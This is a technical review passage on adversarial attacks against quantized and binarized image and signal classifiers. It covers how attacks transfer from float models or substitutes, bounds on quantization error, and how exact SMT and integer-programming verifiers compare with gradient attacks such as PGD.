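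Rounding can protect a network if it removes a small change completely. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, made this precise for classifiers that turn their inputs into bits and look up the bit patterns in memory. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a radius of 0.07, an input value of 0.30 can move only between 0.23 and 0.37, so it crosses no threshold and its bits cannot change. If this is true of every input value, the classifier is provably robust at that point. An input value of 0.34 can cross the threshold at 0.4. Using more thresholds sometimes made attacks much more successful while hardly changing the accuracy on ordinary images.

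Four thresholds divide the input far more coarsely than a typical 8-bit network does, where each code covers at most a few pixel levels. In hidden layers, rounding can increase the shift an attack causes. Lin and colleagues rounded the first layer's output in an image classifier to 3 bits and measured how far an attack shifted it. Rounding reduced the relative shift for small attack radii but increased it for radii above 3. Later layers amplify the shift and push more values into different codes.

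Tests with a single attack step have given conflicting results. With FGSM at a radius of 8, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at 5 bits and 8.5% at 2 bits. Bernhard and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy in the quantized networks, with 17% to 19% at 2 to 4 bits compared with 12% at full precision. The quantized networks lost that advantage under their iterative attack.

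Lin and colleagues also proposed a training method that keeps layers from amplifying changes in their input. It raised the accuracy of quantized networks under FGSM to as much as 51.8%, above that of the full-precision network. Against PGD at the same radius, however, a network trained this way had only 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. The method helped more when combined with training on adversarial examples, raising accuracy under PGD from 43% to 50%.

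Recent findings on robustness are also mixed. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a study in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but those attacks used only the networks' outputs. In tests on language models that write code, *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found the quantized model more robust in 51.59% of the experiments and less robust in 42.86%. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that attacks with a visible patch became more successful as precision fell. Even with the paper's defence, the attacks' success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 24.8% at 32 bits to 26.5% at 8 bits and 31.3% at 2 bits.

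Rehman and Shafique provide the most direct evidence for 8-bit weights and activations, because they also checked for masking. They attacked two classifiers of brain signals with 20 steps of PGD and five random starts. Quantization changed accuracy under attack from 22.83% to 22.57% on the first classifier and from 42.39% to 42.08% on the second. Attack signals made on the full-precision version of the first classifier reduced the quantized version's accuracy to 22.78%, so they were no stronger than the direct attack. The gradients of the two versions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

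They had run these attacks on a simulated quantized network, so they repeated the test on a small Nvidia computer that used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and floating point elsewhere. The simulation and the device gave the same label to 97.84% of the attacked signals on the first classifier and 94.98% on the second. In these tests, 8-bit quantization did not protect the classifiers or prevent a gradient attack from finding their weaknesses.

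## Attacking from a less exact copy

An attacker needs the model file to build a float copy, because the file contains the quantized weights. An attacker who has only the device can train a substitute model on its outputs. A developer has the file but may still prefer to attack the original float model, which already runs in ordinary software and has true gradients.

The replay rejects false candidates from any of these networks, but a search on a less exact network misses more real counterexamples. Some of the images the search finds do not transfer, meaning they fool the less exact network but not the quantized one.

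### Why some attacks do not transfer

Bernhard and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that rounding can map the original value and the attacked value to the same code. In the example neuron, raising the first input code from 60 to 63 leaves the output at 29, but raising it to 64 changes the output to 30. So rounding erases some changes and enlarges others. It erases the most when the codes are very coarse. *TREND* (2020) found that CIFAR-10 networks with 1- or 2-bit inputs resisted attack images made on other networks.

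The second explanation is that the gradients of the two networks point in different directions. Bernhard and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was close to 0 between their full-precision network and their 1- to 4-bit networks. Only 31% of the single-step attack images that fooled the full-precision CIFAR-10 network also fooled all four quantized ones. But the researchers trained these networks separately instead of quantizing one finished network, so the weights differed for reasons other than rounding.

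Rehman and Shafique quantized finished networks to 8 bits, and the gradients stayed nearly parallel for the second brain-signal classifier (0.996) as well as the first (0.998). The signs of the slopes agreed for 97.8% and 98.6% of the input values, respectively. To measure the effect on attacks, they divided the loss of accuracy from transferred attacks by the loss from direct ones:

transfer efficiency = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

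Transfer efficiency measures how effective attacks made on the original float model are against the quantized network, relative to attacks made on the quantized network itself. It is calculated from the quantized network's accuracy without an attack and under each kind of attack. It was 0.994 for the first classifier and 0.979 for the second. Deleting half the weights changed the networks more than quantizing them did, with cosine similarities of 0.921 and 0.901 and transfer efficiencies of 0.963 and 0.897.

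### Transfer between bit widths

Published results on image classifiers seem to conflict on how well attacks transfer. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a variant of PGD with a radius of 16 to make attack images on one ImageNet classifier, then tested them on others with the same or a different architecture. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled a ResNet-18 at each of four bit widths.

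| Images made on | 32-bit target | 8-bit target | 4-bit target | 2-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.0 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8 | 92.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 95.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the earlier reports of poor transfer between bit widths hold only when the two networks share an architecture. When the architectures differ, a 2-bit network is the better source of attack images, even against a 32-bit target. The advantage was smaller in the opposite direction, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, where the 2-bit source did slightly worse than the 32-bit one against 32-bit and 8-bit targets.

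With the same architecture, going from 32 to 8 bits lowered the attack's success rate by one percentage point. Using a 32-bit ResNet-34 against the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered it by eleven. However, most attacks succeed easily at a radius of 16, so the drops might be larger at a smaller radius.

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, report much worse transfer. They quantized three trained classifiers to 8 and 16 bits for microcontrollers, attacked the original float models and ran the resulting images on the integer networks. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, in percent. Without an attack, the float, 16-bit and 8-bit versions all scored about 88%.

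| Attack on the original float model | Original float model | 16-bit network | 8-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest pixel change | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The first two attacks stop at the border between two classes, where even the small rounding errors of a 16-bit network can restore the correct label. This is also why many of their images failed when Bu and colleagues rounded the pixels. The other two attacks made changes two to three times larger in ℓ2 distance, and nearly all of their images transferred. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. At 8 bits, attacks from the original float model transfer if they go well past the border, but not if they stop at it.

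Costa and Pinto also blame misaligned gradients. They report a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the gradients of the float and integer versions of a classifier of coffee plant diseases, but 0.00 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and for one that detects people. The two zeros are hard to believe because they apply even to the 16-bit networks, yet PGD images made on the original float CIFAR-10 model reduced the 16-bit network's accuracy as much as the float model's. A mistake in converting the integer networks back to floating point would explain both findings.

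They did not run gradient attacks on the integer networks because they considered the straight-through estimator unusable when the number format varies within a layer. A float copy can handle the varying formats by applying each array's own scale. They also tried attacks that use only the network's scores, and two of these lowered accuracy more when transferred from the original float model than when run directly on the 8-bit network. The Square Attack with a per-pixel limit left 82.3% accuracy when run directly and 29.9% when transferred, while ZOO left 87.5% and 39.6%, respectively.

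### How far the outputs can differ

An image transfers if the original float model misclassifies it by a wide enough margin. Suppose quantization changes each final score by at most ε. The gap between two scores then changes by at most 2ε, so any image on which a wrong class outscores the correct one by more than 2ε in the float model must also fool the quantized network. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for the minimum lead. Bernhard and colleagues raised this minimum and found that more images transferred, though the changes to the images were larger.

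Researchers have derived upper limits for ε. The simplest kind adds up the effects of rounding the weights in each layer:

ε ≤ Σ e_ℓ · h_ℓ · A_(ℓ+1) · … · A_L

For each layer ℓ of L, h_ℓ is the largest value that enters the layer, A is the layer's amplification (the largest sum of absolute weights for any of its neurons), and e_ℓ is the same sum for the rounding errors of the weights. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) proves a bound of this form. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) derives a similar one by quantizing one layer at a time and adding up the changes.

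These bounds grow quickly with depth. A neuron with 50 inputs and weights of magnitude 0.2 can amplify an error by a factor of 10, so an error that passes through five layers of such neurons could grow 100,000-fold. That would happen only if all the errors added up in the same direction, and real errors largely cancel.

More precise methods consider a particular set of inputs. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) tries to prove a limit on the difference between the original float model and the quantized network for every input within a radius. In the paper's small example, with 4-bit numbers and two inputs, the region contains nine inputs and the largest difference is 0.067. It is 0.044 if only the weights are quantized, so rounding the activations as well increases it by about half. For bigger networks, the tool calculates a range for the difference layer by layer, and uses an exact solver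 if that range is too wide to prove the desired limit.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes the possible values in each layer with a zonotope, a shape given by a centre plus a sum of terms that each vary independently within a fixed range. A weighted sum turns one zonotope into another exactly, but rounding and clipping do not, so the method encloses their staircase-shaped graph in a sloping band. Within the range of codes, for example, the rounded value lies within 0.5 of the original. The method does this for both networks and subtracts the results. A more precise version uses constrained zonotopes to exclude impossible values, such as negative outputs after ReLU.

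The experiments used ten networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the range guaranteed to contain the difference. For comparison, it also gives results for the more precise of the two layer-by-layer methods in QEBVerif, run without the exact solver. The radius is in steps of 1/256.

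| Radius | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

These are upper limits, and the real differences may be far smaller. At a radius of 19, the zonotope ranges differed by less than 0.3% between bit widths, although the rounding steps are 16 times finer at 10 bits than at 6. Most of the width at that radius must therefore come from the method's approximations and the size of the input region. At a radius of 3, a range from −0.7 to 0.7 would guarantee transfer for images on which a wrong class leads by more than 1.4. At larger radii, the bounds are too loose to be useful for this purpose, and replaying an image immediately shows whether it transfers.

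### Attacking a device through a substitute model

Huckelberry and colleagues tested what an attacker can do without access to the model's weights. They attacked two 8-bit classifiers from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for very small devices. One sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other, trained on the Visual Wake Words dataset, detects whether a person is in the picture. The attacker replaces the camera with a microcontroller that feeds in images, and reads the predicted label from the device's output pins.

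The attacker first collects labels for 50,000 images from the target's training set and uses them to train a larger floating-point substitute, either ResNet-50 or MobileNetV1, for ten passes through the data. Both substitutes start with weights learned on ImageNet and share no weights with the target. On CIFAR-10, they agreed with the 8-bit target on 82.7% and 83.8% of images. The attacker then runs FGSM and PGD on the substitute with a radius of 8 and tries the resulting images on the target.

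The next table gives the percentage accuracy of the 8-bit networks on 1,000 test images before and after this attack. Huckelberry and colleagues took the results in the other rows from Costa and Pinto. The Square Attack and ZOO need the network's scores, while the Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only its labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Person detection, before | Person detection, after |
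|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on substitute | 85.3 | 38.0 | 86.1 | 75.7 |
| FGSM on substitute | 85.3 | 50.0 | 86.1 | 73.4 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.5 | 67.8 | 91.0 | 64.6 |
| Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 87.5 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| ZOO | 87.5 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 6.5 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GeoDA | 87.5 | 13.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

The comparison is rough because Costa and Pinto trained their own networks and allowed different changes to the images. Their Square Attack with a per-pixel limit changed pixels by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the substitute attack. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA did far more damage on CIFAR-10 but changed some pixels by 0.08 on average.

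The main advantage of the substitute is that it needs fewer queries. Collecting the labels for CIFAR-10 takes between 0.5 and 3.4 hours, depending on the board, whereas the Square Attack with a per-pixel limit would take between 9.3 and 67.8 hours. If those times cover the same 1,000 images, the Square Attack needs about 1,000 queries per image, and the substitute needs fewer queries in total once the attacker wants to attack more than about 50 images.

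Huckelberry and colleagues say that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but their control experiment contradicts this. The same method reduced the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as far as it reduced the 8-bit network's. They base their argument on the other attacks, which mostly did better against full precision. A simpler explanation is that the substitute avoids the stepped outputs that hamper score-based attacks on quantized networks, and otherwise works about equally well at either precision.

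They attribute the weak results on person detection to the task, arguing that with only two classes an image has to move further to change its label. Costa and Pinto's results suggest that the substitute was the problem instead. Their AutoAttack images, made on the original float model, reduced the 8-bit person detector's accuracy to 2.2%. The best substitute for this task was only 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target. It agreed with the target on 82.1% of images, but with two classes, guessing would give about 50%.

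The original weights also help the attacker on CIFAR-10. Costa and Pinto's Carlini–Wagner images reduced accuracy to 5.6%, although they changed pixels only about a third as much as Huckelberry and colleagues allowed.

Yang and colleagues show how to improve a substitute when the target's architecture and bit width are unknown. They train a 2-bit network for one more pass through the data, switching between rounded and unrounded activations. The attack alternates in the same way, so that its images do not depend on one kind of rounding. With a ResNet-34 as the substitute, this raised the average success rate against nine quantized ImageNet classifiers of other architectures from 81.9% to 93.7%. The average cosine similarity between the substitute's gradients and those of a range of target networks rose only from 0.118 to 0.125. Attacks can therefore transfer well even when the gradients are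 far from parallel.

### When an exact copy is worth building

An attacker who has the model file but not the original float model is better off building a float copy than training a substitute. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of REOM, attacks made through float copies worked much better than attacks made through substitutes, even though the copies left out the rounding.

A developer who has both the file and the original float model can attack the float model first. For an 8-bit network and a radius of 8 or 16, the evidence suggests that this misses few counterexamples if the attack uses the whole radius instead of stopping at the border. Replaying the images on the quantized network takes almost no compute and shows how many transfer.

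The float copy becomes worth the effort in three situations:

- The network uses fewer than 8 bits. In Yang and colleagues' test, the success rate from the original architecture fell from 99.0% at 8 bits to 88.4% at 4 bits.
- The radius is only a few pixel levels. Most successful images then lie close to the border, where small differences between the networks decide the label.
- The developer wants to claim that the network is robust, or to pass the undecided images to an exact solver. Every missed counterexample then makes the network look safer or costs solver time.

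Even when the transfer rate is high, some counterexamples may exist only on the quantized network. To look for these, the developer can use the float copy to attack the images for which the attack on the original float model failed. If a sample of a few hundred yields no new counterexamples, attacking the rest with the copy is unlikely to find many.

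## What exact solvers find that the search misses

When the search finds no counterexample for an image, one may still exist, and an exact solver can settle the question. The solver takes a set of conditions that describe the network's arithmetic, keep each pixel within the radius of its original value, and require some wrong class to win. Any image that meets all the conditions is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is none, the network is robust at the original image. Running the solver and the search on the same images shows how often the search misses a counterexample.

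### A neuron as a bit-vector formula

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. Some accept bit-vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of bits, and processor operations on them such as multiplication, addition and shifts. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) used bit-vectors in the first exact method for networks quantized to more than one bit.

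They assume a simple scheme in which every number has scale 2⁻ᶠ and zero point 0. With F = 4, the example neuron's weights of 0.8 and −0.5 become 13 and −8, and its bias of 0.1 becomes 2. The formula for the neuron has three lines:

s = 13·x₁ − 8·x₂

t = 2 + (s >> 4)

y = 0 if t < 0, 112 if t ≥ 112, and t otherwise

The shift ">> 4" divides by 16 and drops the remainder. The last line is a ReLU capped at 7, whose code is 7 · 16 = 112. The inputs 0.50 and 0.30 have codes 8 and 5, so s = 64, t = 6 and y = 6, which represents 0.375.

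The tester writes such lines for every neuron and leaves the pixels as unknowns. The solver Boolector first tries a quick local search. If that fails, it translates every operation into logic gates and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver, a program for formulas whose variables are only true or false. This translation adds no rounding error because the formula describes the same bits that the device uses.

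Long sums are the main difficulty for exact solvers. A neuron in the first hidden layer of a digit classifier adds 784 products, and a device adds them one after another. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum repeatedly into halves, so the longest chain has 10 additions instead of 783. They also give each sum enough bits to rule out overflow (26 bits for 784 products of 8-bit numbers), so the order of addition can't change the result. On a 6-bit network, splitting the sums cut Boolector's median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With sequential addition, Boolector exceeded the 16-hour limit on every image at 7 bits or more, and three other SMT solvers ran out of time or memory even at 6 bits.

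### The same neuron as linear inequalities

Integer linear programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Huang and colleagues use it because it can represent PyTorch's scales and zero points. In their scheme, the example neuron from the earlier sections has the value

v = 0.2·q₁ − 0.125·q₂ + 21.75

before rounding, where q₁ and q₂ are the input codes. The rounded value y₁ must be a whole number that satisfies two inequalities:

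y₁ − v ≤ 0.5

v − y₁ ≤ 0.5 − ε

For the codes 60 and 40, v is 28.75. The inequalities require y₁ to lie between 28.25 + ε and 29.25, and 29 is the only whole number in that range. The small constant ε replaces "strictly less than", which these solvers usually can't express. Without it, a tie such as v = 28.5 would allow both 28 and 29.

If ε is too large, it can exclude real inputs from the problem. The codes 43 and 15 give v = 28.475. With ε = 0.05, y₁ would have to lie between 28.025 and 28.975, but there is no whole number in that range. The solver would exclude this input, and if it were the only counterexample, the solver would wrongly report that the network is robust. In this neuron v changes in multiples of 0.005, so ε = 0.005 is small enough. Huang and colleagues choose ε from the multiplier in the same way.

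The two inequalities also round every tie up, unlike PyTorch. For the codes 40 and 10, v is exactly 28.5, so the encoding gives 29 and `torch.round` gives 28.

ReLU and clipping require a choice between two cases, which a 0–1 variable b can express. In slightly shortened form, y = max(y₁, 20) becomes

y ≥ y₁, y ≥ 20, y ≤ y₁ + K·b, y ≤ 20 + K·(1 − b)

where K is a very large constant. If b = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to equal y₁. If b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal 20. The upper limit of 255 needs another 0–1 variable.

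The solver first solves an easier problem that ignores the whole-number requirement. It then splits the problem into cases such as b = 0 and b = 1 until it has an answer. A large K makes the easier problem nearly useless because it barely limits y. With K = 1,000, y₁ = 19 and b = 0.5, y can be anything from 20 to 519, although the correct value is 20. If the tester can first show that y₁ always lies between 15 and 40, they can replace the two Ks with 5 and 20, and y can then be at most 21.5 for the same y₁ and b.

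Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, say that these large constants make one-bit networks slow to verify. They add inequalities, one layer at a time, that exclude activation patterns that no allowed input can produce. They also let the solver choose the wrong class, whereas earlier methods solved a separate problem for each class. Within the same time limit, their method proved robustness at larger radii than earlier integer programs did.

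### When an exact answer can be wrong

Integer-programming solvers calculate in floating point and accept small violations of the inequalities. Gurobi, which Huang and colleagues use, by default accepts a 0–1 variable that is within 0.00001 of a whole number. If K = 1,000,000, then b = 0.00001 counts as 0 but still loosens y ≤ y₁ + K·b by 10 codes. The solver may then return an image that is not a counterexample, and replaying the image will reveal the error. Numerical errors can also make the solver discard a real counterexample and produce a false proof of robustness, which a replay can't detect because there is no image to replay.

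*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a floating-point digit classifier detectors that react to the number format in use. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. State-of-the-art verifiers tested on networks of this kind did not account for everything the networks could do once deployed. Bit-vector formulas avoid this problem if they describe the device's own rounding and overflow. Giacobbe and colleagues' formula describes a simpler scheme than PyTorch's, so proofs based on it do not apply to a PyTorch network.

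Solvers can also contain ordinary bugs. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that tools in the annual verification competition have repeatedly given wrong answers. Their solver for one-bit networks writes a proof whenever it finds no counterexample, and a separate program checks the proof. This worked for 99% of such cases in their benchmark. While building the checker, they found a bug in their solver.

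### How hard the problem is

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the condition on its outputs is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and probably many harder problems. Verifying a network in exact real arithmetic, with linear conditions, is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify in principle, which partly explains why the tools for them lag behind.

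The proof translates statements of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that ..." into networks. If "for every" applies to k of the variables, there are 2ᵏ cases. The network handles them all at once with numbers that are 2ᵏ bits long, one bit for each case. For k = 20, each number has 1,048,576 bits, but writing down that bit count takes only 21 binary digits, so the description of the problem stays short.

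In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete with either linear or bit-vector conditions. To show that the problem is in NP, they guess an input, run the network on it and check the output, which is the same as a replay. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only if the conditions are bit-vector formulas and the bit width is a separate part of the input, written in binary. This setting allows million-bit numbers, which no real device computes with. With linear conditions, the problem remains NP-complete even in this setting. Alsmann and colleagues think many people have misread the 2020 result.

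Local robustness needs only linear conditions, namely a lower and upper limit for each pixel and a comparison of two scores for each wrong class. Verifying a finished 8-bit network is therefore in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying a full-precision one. The 8-bit network can still be slower to verify in practice, because solvers for ordinary ReLU networks benefit from long stretches on which the network is linear, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that rounding breaks these up into a huge number of flat pieces.

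### Counterexamples missed at 6 to 10 bits

Giacobbe and colleagues compared their solver with a gradient attack, the basic iterative method (also known as iterated FGSM). They tested both on a digit classifier of 890 neurons: 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32, and 10 outputs. They quantized the classifier to between 6 and 10 bits, keeping the input at 8 bits. The radius was 1 for the first 200 test images and 2 for the next 100. At least one method ran out of time on 56 of the 300 images, which left 244 for the comparison.

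| Bits | Median solver time | Non-robust images | Missed by the attack, of all 244 | Missed, of correctly classified but attackable images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 30.3% | 1.2% | 3 of 9 |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 13.5% | 1.6% | 4 of 13 |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 11.1% | 0.8% | 2 of 8 |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 8.6% | 0.8% | 2 of 7 |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 8.6% | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The paper reports that the attack missed 10% of the non-robust images at 7 bits. This makes the attack look better than it was, because "non-robust" seems to include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. At 7 bits the network classified 224 of the 244 images correctly (91.8%), and 211 were robust (86.5%), which leaves 13 that were classified correctly but were not robust. The published share of non-robust images is 13.5%, or 33 images, which equals these 13 plus the 20 that were misclassified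 from the start. The numbers add up in the same way at the other bit widths. An attack can't miss an image that is already misclassified, so all 4 misses at 7 bits must be among the 13.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages and depends on this reading. The paper's formal definition of robustness only requires the label to stay the same, even if it is wrong. However, the paper also describes the gap of about 4% between ordinary and robust accuracy as the non-robust samples, which fits the calculation.

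On this reading, the attack missed between a quarter and a third of the counterexamples at 6 to 9 bits, but the counts are tiny. A result of 4 misses among 13 images is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 61%. The five rows also use the same images, so they are not five independent tests. The 56 excluded images may well have been harder than average for both the attack and the solver. On the other hand, a surrogate gradient should do worst at radii of 1 and 2, and Giacobbe and colleagues do not report the attack's step size, number of steps or restarts. A longer search might have found some of the missed counterexamples.

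They also tested whether a solver for the original float model can replace one that handles the quantized network. They used Reluplex, which treats the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. At 7 bits, 6.6% of the images were robust on the original float model but not on the quantized network, and 1.6% were robust only on the quantized network. At both 9 and 10 bits, each figure was 0.4%, or one image.

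Even where both networks were vulnerable, some of Reluplex's attack images did not fool the quantized network:

| Bits | Attack images that failed on the quantized network | Number of images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 1 of 13 |
| 7 | 6% | 1 of 17 |
| 8 | 10% | 2 of 20 |
| 9 | 20% | 4 of 20 |
| 10 | 20% | 4 of 20 |

Giacobbe and colleagues infer that attacks must be targeted more precisely as numerical precision increases, but one to four failures per row are too few to establish this trend. If the totals include images that were misclassified before any attack, real attacks failed more often than the percentages suggest. The original float model would then have only 8 images that it classified correctly and that an attack could change.

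Results for one bit width do not carry over to another. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, and others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8.

More recent work on 8-bit networks, such as Rehman and Shafique's tests on brain signals, compares attacks only with each other, so it cannot reveal counterexamples that all of them miss.

### An integer program for one-bit networks

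Khalil and colleagues compared a gradient attack with the best possible attack on one-bit networks. Their integer program maximizes the lead of a wrong class over the class that the network predicts. The wrong class is the one with the second-highest score on the original image. They used digit and clothing classifiers with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, and attacked 100 test images from each dataset.

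The program found the best attack only on the smallest networks. It took an average of 27 seconds per image on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, at a radius of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 units per layer, the average rose to 777 seconds, and at larger radii most runs reached the solver's limit of 1,800 seconds.

Where the program did finish, it often changed the label of images on which iterated FGSM had failed. This led Khalil and colleagues to develop IProp, which splits the large problem into small ones:

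1. Work out which pattern of on and off units in the last hidden layer would favour the wrong class most.
2. Pick a few units that do not fit this pattern, at first 5% of the layer's width. The goal is to switch them and keep the units that already fit.
3. Solve a small integer program for the layer before: which pattern there achieves as much of this goal as possible? Repeat back to the first hidden layer.
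4. Look for pixel changes within the radius that produce as much of the first layer's pattern as possible.
5. Run the changed image through the real network, and keep the change if the wrong class has gained on the predicted one. Then return to step 2.

Each small problem takes a few seconds. IProp can't prove that a network is robust, but on small networks with small radii it changed almost as many labels as the full integer program, and it beat iterated FGSM on nearly all networks and radii. FGSM barely improved after the first 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. The best results came from starting IProp from the result of a 5-second FGSM run instead of the original image, which could raise its success rate considerably.

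The comparison probably overstates the weakness of gradient attacks in general, since this FGSM used hard tanh in the forward pass too, and Gupta and Ajanthan's scaled PGD later outperformed IProp. The time limits are also unclear, since the paper gives both a 3-minute cutoff for all methods and a 1,800-second limit for the solver. The integer program also allows fractional pixel values. A radius of 0.01 is about 2.5 pixel levels, so some of the program's attacks may fail once pixel values are rounded to whole levels.

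### PGD and exact accuracy on whole test sets

The largest comparison comes from Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). They verified one-bit networks on every test image in two datasets, with almost no timeouts, so they know the true accuracy under attack.

Their solver uses the fact that a one-bit neuron only counts how many conditions on its inputs are true. Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1, the weights are +1, −1 and +1, and the neuron switches on if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. This happens exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true. The solver marks the neuron as on as soon as two are true, and as off as soon as two are false. An ordinary SAT solver needs many extra variables to express this. Building the counting into the solver made it more than a hundred times faster.

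The next table compares accuracy after 100 steps of PGD with exact accuracy, the percentage of images that the solver proved robust. It covers networks with two convolutional layers, trained on adversarial examples at the same radius as in the test. The full-precision networks have the same architecture, and their results come from an earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues. The share of counterexamples missed, calculated from the published accuracies, is the proportion of correctly classified, non-robust images on which PGD found no counterexample. The table gives ranges where the full-precision solver timed out, which happened on up to 2.5% of the images.

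| Images and radius | One-bit: PGD | One-bit: exact | Missed | Full precision: PGD | Full precision: exact | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 93.47 | 89.29 | 51% | 95.13 | 94.33 | 17–18% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 80.70 | 66.42 | 51% | 92.05 | 80.68 | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 33.70 | 26.13 | 37% | 49.92 | 45.93 | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 24.60 | 18.93 | 30% | 26.78 | 20.27 | 23–32% |

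PGD missed between 30% and 51% of the counterexamples in the one-bit networks. It missed a larger share when the test radius was larger than the training radius. A digit classifier trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.3 had 70.68% accuracy under PGD, but its exact accuracy was 25.45%. For a larger network in the same test, the figures were 86.98% and 40.14%, so PGD missed about four in five counterexamples.

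The surrogate gradient can't be the only cause of the misses, because PGD with true gradients missed about two thirds of the counterexamples in the full-precision digit classifier at 0.3. The full-precision networks had a clearly lower share of misses in two of the other three rows and a similar share in the third. The two groups may have set up PGD differently, so small differences mean little.

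These one-bit networks are also unusually hard to attack with gradients. Jia and Rinard round pixels in steps of 0.61 for digits and 0.064 for CIFAR-10, each slightly more than twice the largest radius. Each pixel can therefore take at most two codes, and many can take only one. In the digit images, a black pixel changes code at 0.305, just beyond the largest radius of 0.3. A surrogate slope of 1 doesn't distinguish the pixels that are close enough to a threshold to change code. An 8-bit network has much finer input steps, so the search may miss far fewer attacks on it.

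The choice of surrogate affected how often PGD succeeded. On one network, it succeeded on 19.82% of the images with the slope of hard tanh, the usual choice for one-bit networks, and on 23.25% with the slope of ordinary tanh. Jia and Rinard then used the slope 1 − tanh²(αr), where r is the input to the sign function, and repeatedly adjusted α during training to make the attack as strong as possible. They compared this slope with hard tanh's on a larger CIFAR-10 network, using each in both training and testing. The network trained with hard tanh had an accuracy of 22.79% under PGD and an exact accuracy of 11.13%, while the one trained with the adjusted slope had 24.69% and 20.08%. Much of the second network's advantage is real robustness, because it had trained against a stronger attack.

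PGD can rank two networks in the wrong order. At an attack radius of 0.1, the smaller digit classifier had 93.47% accuracy under PGD when trained at a radius of 0.1 and 91.74% when trained at 0.3. The exact accuracies were 89.29% and 90.24%, so the network trained at 0.3 was slightly better. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10.

### Margin and distance

Solvers and searches also tend to return different kinds of counterexample. An SMT or SAT solver stops at the first image that meets its conditions, even if the wrong class wins by a single code. Such an image may not work on a device that rounds slightly differently, just as some of Reluplex's images did not work on the quantized networks. PGD keeps raising the loss, so its images can end up well past the decision boundary unless the tester stops the search at the first successful replay.

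To get a wider margin from a solver, the tester can either require a minimum lead, such as 3 codes, or maximize the lead, as Khalil and colleagues do. If the solver finds nothing with a required minimum, it has ruled out only counterexamples with a lead at least that large. Maximizing the lead takes longer because, as Kim and Luedtke explain, a solver that only has to verify can stop as soon as it has found a positive lead or proved that none is possible.

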